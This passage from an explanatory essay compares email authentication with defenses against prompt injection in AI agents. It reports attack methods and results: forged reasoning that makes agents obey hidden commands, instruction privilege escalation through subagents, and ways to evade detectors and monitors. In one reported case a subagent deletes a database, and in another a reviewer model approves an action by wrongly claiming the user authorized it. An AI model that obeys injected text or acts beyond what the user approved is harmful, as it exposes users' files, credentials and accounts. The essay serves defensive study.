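| A mailing list adds a footer to Ana's email | `list.example` | none | `partner.example` | Fail |

### What a pass leaves open

A DMARC pass means that the domain's owner authorized the use of the domain for that message. It doesn't confirm the part of the address before the @ sign, so it can't distinguish between two people at the same domain. Herr and Levine add that a pass doesn't mean a message is safe, and that DMARC doesn't address lookalike domains or a false name displayed next to the address.

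A spammer can pass email authentication by using his own domain, which costs little. A hijacked account is harder to detect, because the domain is familiar and the message passes every check of its origin. Some domain owners also make forgery easy by listing whole networks in their SPF records. Anyone who can send mail from those networks can then pass as the domain.

An attacker can even get a trusted sender to sign text the attacker wrote. In April 2025, the developer Nick Johnson described a phishing email that carried a valid Google signature. The attackers had registered an app with Google and put their message in the app's name. Google's servers copied the name into an automatic security alert and signed the alert, which the attackers then forwarded to their targets.

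Legitimate mail can also fail these checks. A forwarding service sends Ana's message from a computer that isn't on her firm's list, so SPF fails, but her DKIM signature usually stays valid. A mailing list that adds a footer makes the signature invalid too. If subscribers' mail servers then reject the message, the list software may treat their addresses as invalid and unsubscribe them.

For this reason, Herr and Levine forbid receivers to reject a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject". They concede that few receivers take such precautions. Most mailing-list software now avoids the problem by changing the From line, for example to the list's own address. Another approach, ARC, lets forwarders pass along the results of earlier checks, but it is not yet widely used.

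### The bulk-sender rules of 2024

For years, domain owners could choose whether to authenticate their mail. Surveys cited in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found that between 45% and 54% of the million most popular domains had SPF records.

Large mail providers then made authentication a condition of delivery. Google began requiring some form of it in 2022, and *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75%. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that stricter rules for bulk senders would start in February 2024.

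Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one sending close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day. These senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, and at least one of them must match the domain in the From line. They must also publish a DMARC record, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. In November 2025, Google tightened enforcement, which can include permanently rejecting messages.

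Google later reported that Gmail users were sent 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. These figures imply a fall from about 408 billion to 143 billion. According to Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance*, the number of organizations with DMARC grew by 2.32 million between February and December 2024, more than twice the rate of the year before. That increase is only about 3% of the 73 million domains Red Sift tracks. Valimail and Red Sift both sell DMARC services.

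These figures measure authentication, not spam. If a spammer starts signing his mail, the number of unauthenticated messages falls even though he sends as much spam as before. Google also reported that users saw 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but it credited new security features in general.

The rules also have gaps. Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", so a sender can comply without asking anyone to block forgeries of its domain. The rules also cover only mail to personal accounts, so if the office worker's company uses Google Workspace, they don't apply to the mail she receives at work.

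Authentication reliably ties a message to a domain, but the requirement to keep spam reports low makes recipients' complaints count against that domain. This works well for companies that send thousands of messages a day under one name, but poorly against a stranger who sends one email from a new domain.

### Signed software

Code signing works the same way. A software maker signs a program with a private key, and a certificate links the matching public key to the maker's name. A computer can then confirm who signed the program and that nobody has changed it since.

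The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, installed drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, the attackers inserted malicious code into an update before the company signed it, and as many as 18,000 customers received the update with a valid signature. As with email, the check correctly identified an origin that was no longer trustworthy.

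### Role marks inside a language model

A harness also uses role tokens to record where text came from. With an encoder like the one Yang and colleagues built, a stranger can't type a real role token into an email, so the token itself can be as hard to forge as a DKIM signature.

Role tokens appear only where a message begins and ends, so the model has to keep track of the role across everything in between. Some researchers instead mark every token with a role embedding. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and in a simple version of this method the harness's label adds a second list:

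**x**ₜ = **e**(tokenₜ) + **r**(roleₜ).

The word "forward" then enters the model as one list of numbers when the worker types it and as a different list when it comes from an email. This makes the role harder to lose, but the model still has to learn what to do with the difference, and the formula doesn't prevent it from following an instruction that carries the tool's **r**.

Ye and colleagues found with their probe that the style of a text can matter more to a model than its role mark. In another test, they took a conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning, and measured how strongly the model represented that reasoning as its own. The average was 85% with the correct role marks, 83% with no marks, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text.

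An attacker can make a malicious command more likely to succeed by imitating the model's reasoning, as GPT-Red learned to do. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in a web page that an agent had to summarize. The plain command succeeded at most 2% of the time against most of the models. Adding forged reasoning in favor of obeying it raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

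The forged argument didn't have to make sense. In a separate test with harmful requests in a chat, absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%). But when another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Because the researchers changed the style deliberately, this is stronger evidence for the effect of style than a correlation would be. However, the rewriting may have changed more than the style.

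Simply claiming that text came from the user can also make a model represent it more strongly as user text. The researchers wrote 212 introductions for one command and measured how strongly the model represented the command as user text with each. Introductions that claimed the text came from the user made up only 24% of the total but all of the top 5%. The further a passage was from the start of the conversation, the less the model represented it as part of the system message, and inserting system marks did not change this.

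The probes covered only four models of up to 120 billion parameters, and newer models resist the published versions of these attacks much better. In a study discussed below, He, Chen and colleagues tried forged reasoning with 13 goals on each of six newer agents. The attack succeeded in four of the 78 combinations of goal and agent, all with the same agent. The newer models may have become better at tracking roles, or their developers may have trained them on this specific attack, which would be the memorization that Ye and colleagues warn about.

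Ye and colleagues suggest that a defense could compare the role the harness assigned with the role the probe measures, and treat a mismatch as a warning. DMARC makes a similar comparison between the domain in the From line and the domains that passed the other checks. For a mail assistant, however, a mismatch would be common, because people write most emails and the text sounds like a person wrote it.

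### When the harness raises the rank

Even a model that always respected role marks would be misled if the marks were wrong. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that harnesses for coding agents can assign the wrong rank during normal operation.

The problem arises when a harness starts a new conversation partway through a task. An agent can hand part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent. The first agent writes the assignment, and the harness passes it on as a user message. If the first agent took the assignment from a file, text that began as tool output now has the authority of a user message.

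The researchers rank the levels as tool < user < system. Let *P*(*c*) be the level at which a piece of text *c* first reached a model, and *P*ₖ(*c*) its level in the *k*-th conversation. They call it instruction privilege escalation when

*P*ₖ(*c*) > *P*(*c*).

The attacker's text is a user message in the subagent's conversation, so the instruction hierarchy requires the subagent to obey it. The attacker hasn't forged a role mark, and the subagent hasn't misidentified the message's role.

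The experiment tested six coding agents against 13 attack goals, including stealing credentials, deleting a database and gaining remote control of the computer. The agents were setting up a harmless to-do application, and the attacks came from files in its folder. The malicious code was in plain text, so the models could recognize it. The researchers allowed up to ten attempts per goal and first tried three older kinds of attack that left the text at the tool level. The table shows the results when the agents could act without review.

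| Agent | Model | Goals achieved at tool level | Goals achieved after escalation | Success per attempt with escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
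| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

Most of the failed attacks failed before their text reached the higher rank. Attacks that got that far succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. In one case, a Claude Code subagent deleted the database and then asked whether the user had intended this.

Three of the agents have an optional reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks each action. The reviewers stopped every tool-level attack but none of the 13 goals after escalation. Codex's reviewer correctly classified one action as high risk, then allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although the user had approved nothing. The reviewer relied on the same incorrect role mark as the subagent, so the second check wasn't independent of the first.

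Some harnesses also let an agent save a goal or schedule a task, and later present the saved text as a user message. The researchers tested four such cases, and the attacks achieved all 13 attack goals in each. They also raised text to the system level through a subagent's standing instructions. When these instructions described the harmful behavior openly, the attacks succeeded in 55 of the 117 combinations of goal and setup, and in none with Claude Code. When the instructions didn't state it openly, the attacks succeeded in all 117.

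The change of rank may not explain the whole effect, because a subagent also starts with a short assignment and lacks the surrounding text that might have made the first agent suspicious. The researchers could have tried to separate these two explanations by giving a subagent the same short assignment marked as tool output.

Text can gain authority when a harness loses track of where the text came from. Email forwarding causes the opposite error. If a relay obscures the origin of Ana's message, the message tends to fail authentication, and the worker may lose legitimate mail.

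A harness could prevent this by giving any text an agent writes the lowest rank of anything that agent has read. Ordinary code can enforce that rule, but it would be very restrictive, because an agent that had read a single file could no longer give a subagent any instructions with a user's authority. A milder version would mark assignments as written by an agent and show the reviewer the user's original request.

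### A fixed rule and a learned tendency

A mail server calculates the DMARC result from public records, the sender's IP address and the message's digital signature. An impersonator can't turn a fail into a pass by imitating someone's writing style. The receiver may weigh the result with other evidence, including a content score, but an administrator can instead write a rule that quarantines every message that fails, whatever it contains.

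For a language model, the role mark is one input among many. Under a fixed rule against commands in tool output, the model would never follow one, whatever its wording. Training makes the model unlikely to follow commands in the wordings the developer tries, and probably in similar ones. When Ye and colleagues tried to make an agent leak data, they always used the same wording for the command and delivered it as tool output, but its success rate still varied widely with the text around it.

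A developer can still use a message's origin in a fixed rule, as long as ordinary code applies the rule. When the worker tells the mail assistant to do what Ana asks, the harness could first check that the email passed DMARC for `partner.example` and disable file sharing if it didn't. This would stop the forged message, but not one sent from Ana's hijacked account or one where she had pasted in the stranger's text. It also wouldn't stop an email the stranger sends under his own name, which passes DMARC, unless the harness limits what actions each sender's messages can lead to.

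## When one model is both the defense and the target

Suppose the stranger sends the same email to two companies. At the first, a spam filter checks incoming mail, and an employee uses an ordinary mail program to open whatever gets through. At the second, the office worker's assistant processes the mailbox without a detector checking the mail first, so only the assistant's learned resistance stops it from forwarding the contracts.

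### One email in two designs

The spam filter scores an email by applying a list of rules and adding up points. The stranger's wording affects the score, but it can't change the rules or how the filter adds. The assistant computes every token of its summary, and of any tool call, from a sequence that includes his sentences. It has no separate step for judging the email, so his text is an input to the same computation that has to reject it. If he writes that the company has already approved the transfer, the filter can at most match those words to a rule, but the assistant may treat this claim as a reason to act.

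The two designs also leave different records. SpamAssassin can write an email's score and the matching rules into its header. If the stranger's email scored 4.1, an administrator can later see which rules produced that score and count how many other messages a threshold of 4.0 would have stopped. The assistant's harness can log the conversation and every tool call, but when the assistant ignores the planted line, the log contains only an ordinary summary, whether the assistant had a 3% or a 0.001% chance of starting to write the forwarding command. A company that runs its own model could save these probabilities, but it would have to build a separate check to use them.

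A spam filter can treat a borderline score differently from a clear one, for example by moving the email to a spam folder where the recipient can still find it. A developer can train an assistant to ask the user about suspicious instructions, but the model that decides whether to ask is the same one that may have already accepted the injected instruction.

Injection detectors benefit less than spam filters do from sending uncertain cases to a person. *Confidently Wrong* found that three detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of between about 0.1% and 0.7% of being attacks, so a rule for reviewing uncertain cases would have let these through too. Any missed attack must have had a low score, because the thresholds were between 0.4% and 2.8%, but the average missed attack scored 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold.

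### What one failure gives away

If a spam filter misses an email asking an employee to forward some contracts, the attack still fails unless she does it. Suppose the filter misses 5% of such emails and employees obey 2% of the ones they receive. The attack then succeeds once in 1,000 emails. An assistant that resists 99% of injections misses fewer attacks than the filter, but the attack succeeds once in 100 emails, ten times as often, because no person has to act on the assistant's mistake.

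A web application firewall may also have a second defense behind it. If the application uses parameterized queries, the database treats an SQL injection that gets past the firewall as ordinary data and doesn't execute it. The attacker therefore needs both a gap in the firewall and a flaw in the application. With model-enforced privilege, the attacker needs to succeed only once, because an email that overcomes the model's resistance also lets the attacker use the model's privileges.

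An agent acts with its user's powers. Fortune (2025) gives the example of hidden text on a web page that tells an agent to share the user's emails or drain a bank account. Because the agent would be logged in as the user, the bank would receive a request that looks legitimate. The same text may also work on other customers' agents.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the employee, so its software limits the refund amount. If an agent can refund at most $50 per customer, a successful injection by one customer costs no more than that. A limit on quantity protects secrets less well, because an attacker may want only one file. For files, the harness has to block the transfer or ask the user first.

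### Finishing the task despite the attack

Learned resistance also has advantages over a filter. The assistant has the worker's request, so it can compare an instruction in an email with what she asked for. And no weaker program can block a harmless email before the assistant reads it.

The assistant can also ignore a planted line and still use the rest of the document. When a user asks for something harmful, the model only has to refuse, but He et al. point out that refusing isn't enough against an indirect injection, because the user's request is legitimate and the agent needs the material around the planted line to complete it.

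Suppose a worker asks an assistant to summarize a supplier's ten-page report, and someone has added a comment containing an injection. A detector that discards the whole report stops the attack, but the worker gets no summary. With such a detector, anyone who can comment on a shared document could hide the document from the assistant by writing something that looks like an attack.

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how defenses affect an agent's work on AgentDojo. Without a defense, an agent based on GPT-4.1 completed the user's task and avoided the attacker's in 64.3% of the attacked cases. With a ProtectAI detector, the rate fell to 29.7%. The detector wrongly flagged 28.4% of the clean tool results, so false alarms probably account for much of the drop.

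Learned resistance doesn't guarantee that an agent will complete its tasks either. Shi and colleagues left SecAlign out of their comparison because it performed poorly on these tasks even without an attack. But the Qwen model that He and colleagues trained still completed most of its tasks under attack.

### Detectors weaker than the model

Developers can combine the two designs by putting a detector in front of a model that has learned resistance. The detector has to be fast, so it is usually much smaller than the model. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most detectors process only 512 tokens at a time, while GPT-5.1 accepts 400,000. Checking a long document piece by piece doesn't solve the problem. The researchers spread malicious instructions so thinly over long prompts that no piece looked suspicious, and several detectors missed every attack. Larger models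 such as Gemini 3 Pro could still identify the malicious intent, although a model that recognizes an instruction won't necessarily obey it.

The gap is in ability as well as length. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes attackers who hide instructions in puzzles or role-play that a small model can't decode but the main model can. The proof that no fast filter can protect every model relies on an extreme version of this gap in ability.

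Shi and colleagues tested how large a detector needs to be by asking Qwen3 models of three sizes to find injections. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 62.6% of clean tool results when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it missed 75.7% of the injections. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 26.6% of injections without reasoning and 15.8% with it. For the 32-billion-parameter model, both error rates were close to zero with or without reasoning.

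Even a weak detector can make an attack harder, because the attacker has to write text that gets past the detector and still works on the model. In *Confidently Wrong*, a language model rewrote 91 injections as innocent-sounding prose, and the researcher kept the version of each that the detector, Prompt Guard 2, scored lowest. The detector's miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, but the injections' success rate against a small Qwen model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%.

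The rewriting may have left the attacker worse off. In a larger test, attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. If that was also true of these 91 injections, about 23% of the originals would have both passed the detector and worked, compared with 15% after rewriting. An attacker who tested each version on the target model as well as the detector would do better.

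### Detectors as strong as the model

A developer can close the gap by using a detector as capable as the main model, but Red Hat notes that this makes every request slower and uses more tokens. If two equally large models both process the worker's forty emails, reading her mail takes roughly twice as much computation.

PromptArmor is a detector of this kind. It asks a general-purpose model whether a tool result contains an injection and, if it does, has the model copy out the injected text. Ordinary code then finds that text in the tool result, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it before the agent receives the rest.

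When GPT-4.1 was both the detector and the agent, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 72.0% of its tasks, more than without a defense. A separate detector can therefore also let an agent finish its work, as long as the detector removes only the injection.

Without PromptArmor, at least one of four standard attacks hijacked the GPT-4.1 agent in 54.5% of cases. When used as a detector, the same model missed 0.13% of the injections and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean results. So a model may detect an injection when asked to look for one, yet follow it while working on something else. Kariyappa and Suh found the same pattern when they asked Gemma about conflicting instructions.

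These four attacks used conspicuous wording, such as a heading that announced an important message. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks that an automated tool had refined against the defended agent, and they succeeded in only 0.34% of cases. A stronger attacker might succeed more often, since *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks got past every detector it tested and the model behind them, even when several detectors worked together.

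### Shared blind spots

Layers of security work because they are unlikely to fail in the same place, so a second check adds little if it fails on the same emails as the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses this problem in software that language models write, defend and test. A model that tends to miss a flaw in one role will tend to miss it in the others.

If a detector misses an attack with probability *p* and the model follows it with probability *q*, the chance that both fail is

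*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each fails on 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, ρ is zero and 1% of attacks get past both. If ρ is 0.56, 6% do. If ρ is 1, the detector adds nothing.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations among language models that had to choose the better of two answers. With *n* judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the group provides about as much evidence as

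*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The table shows the results for 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
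| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok were the most accurate group, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation between leading models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. The small models therefore added more independent evidence, but they made many more mistakes, and the vote of all eleven was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok.

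The judges weren't looking for injections, so a developer can't use these correlations to calculate how often a detector and a mail assistant will fail together. Before paying for a second model, the developer would have to run both on the same attacks and count how often both fail.

*Confidently Wrong* found that four injection detectors most often missed the same kind of attack. These attacks, the harder ones in the paper, told the model to change the form of its answer, for example by translating or encoding it, and contained nothing that sounded harmful. The three small detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of them. The fourth detector, a general-purpose model called Qwen2.5-7B that the researcher asked to judge the same texts, missed 80%.

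The causes differed. Qwen usually gave attacks higher scores than harmless documents, but its threshold came from a different kind of text and was too high for these documents. A developer could catch more of the attacks by lowering the threshold, an adjustment that learned resistance doesn't allow. The small detectors' scores for attacks and harmless documents overlapped so much that no threshold worked well. Even with thresholds chosen for these documents, the small detectors missed at least 96% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

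### A second call to the same model

Developers can also add a second check by calling the same model again with a different question. The output monitor that Guo and colleagues added to GPT-5-Mini-R works this way. In the second call, the model receives the conversation, the answer and the rules for ranking instructions, and checks whether the answer breaks those rules.

Human attackers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks without the monitor and 7.1% with it, but those rates are based on only 31 and 19 successes. If the tasks are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about zero to 9.5 percentage points, so chance could account for much of it. But the monitor also slowed OpenAI's trained attacker, which makes a real benefit more likely.

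On fixed attacks, the monitor and the other additions that Guo and colleagues tried helped GPT-5-Mini-R little, and some did harm. This is probably because the trained model commits few violations for them to catch, while a second model call can still reject or spoil a good answer.

The monitor's verdict is separate from the answer, so a developer can log it. In the fixed tests, the verdict was a score from 1 to 5, so the developer can also adjust the threshold. But the monitor has to process the attacker's text, which can influence the monitor too.

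*Confidently Wrong* measured this effect on about 210 malicious texts by adding a sentence that told the detector the text was safe. Qwen's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%. The same sentence lowered the miss rates of two of the small detectors, Prompt Guard 2 from 55.7% to 4.3% and ProtectAI from 68.1% to 18.6%. These detectors don't follow instructions, and the added sentence made the text look more like the injections they had learned to recognize. A small detector could therefore help protect a larger one from such sentences, at least until attackers find less obvious wording.

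### Asking a model to reveal that it was hijacked

Known-answer detection tries to detect injected instructions by using a model's vulnerability to them. The software gives a separate detection model the email, along with an instruction to repeat a secret string and ignore the email. If the model returns the string, the software treats the email as clean. Otherwise, it flags the email as containing an instruction that the model followed instead.

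Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, deliberately made the detection model easier to hijack, so that an injection would be more likely to disrupt the test. Their training alternated between searching for injections that passed the test and still hijacked the main model, and adjusting the detection model to catch them. In their own experiments, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of attacks of any existing type.

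It did much worse in other researchers' tests. Shi and colleagues found that it missed 48.8% of the injections on AgentDojo. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) identified a flaw in the method itself. The test and the email are in the same prompt, and the detection model is supposed to follow any instructions in the email. An attacker who knows about the test can therefore write an email that makes the detection model give the expected answer. Keeping the string secret doesn't help, because the detection model needs it to pass the test.

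Choudhary and colleagues wrote attacks that such detectors caught as little as 1.5% of the time and that succeeded against the main model up to 88% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* also reported attacks on DataSentinel that achieved their goal over 80% of the time, about as often as against an undefended model. Making the detection model more obedient had also made it easier for an attacker to control the test's result.

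A detector such as *PIShield* can reach a separate verdict by reading the main model's internal states instead of asking a model for an answer. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) favors this approach because an external guard has to run another model and has no access to the main model's internal states. Learned resistance produces no score of its own, but the detector could supply one for a developer to log and compare with a threshold. The attacker's text still affects the internal states, but to evade detection it would have to hijack the model without producing a pattern that the detector recognizes.

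### A reader without powers

A developer can also assume that some emails will hijack the model that reads them, and give that model no powers to misuse. Red Hat describes a design called type-directed privilege separation, which divides the work between two agents. The first processes untrusted text but can't act. It passes on only data of approved types, such as a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list. The second can act, but it never receives the original text. The stranger might make the first agent report the wrong meeting date, but he can't send a sentence about contracts through a field that accepts only dates.

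Red Hat notes that agents sometimes perform worse in this design because the second agent lacks context. Developers also have to build the system around each application, and an attacker can still waste the first agent's time and tokens.

A summary of the day's email doesn't fit into a date or a list. But the harness could show the first agent's summary to the worker and keep it from the second agent. If the stranger hijacked the first agent, he could put a misleading sentence in the summary, but the attack would work only if the worker acted on it, as with a spam message that got past the filter.
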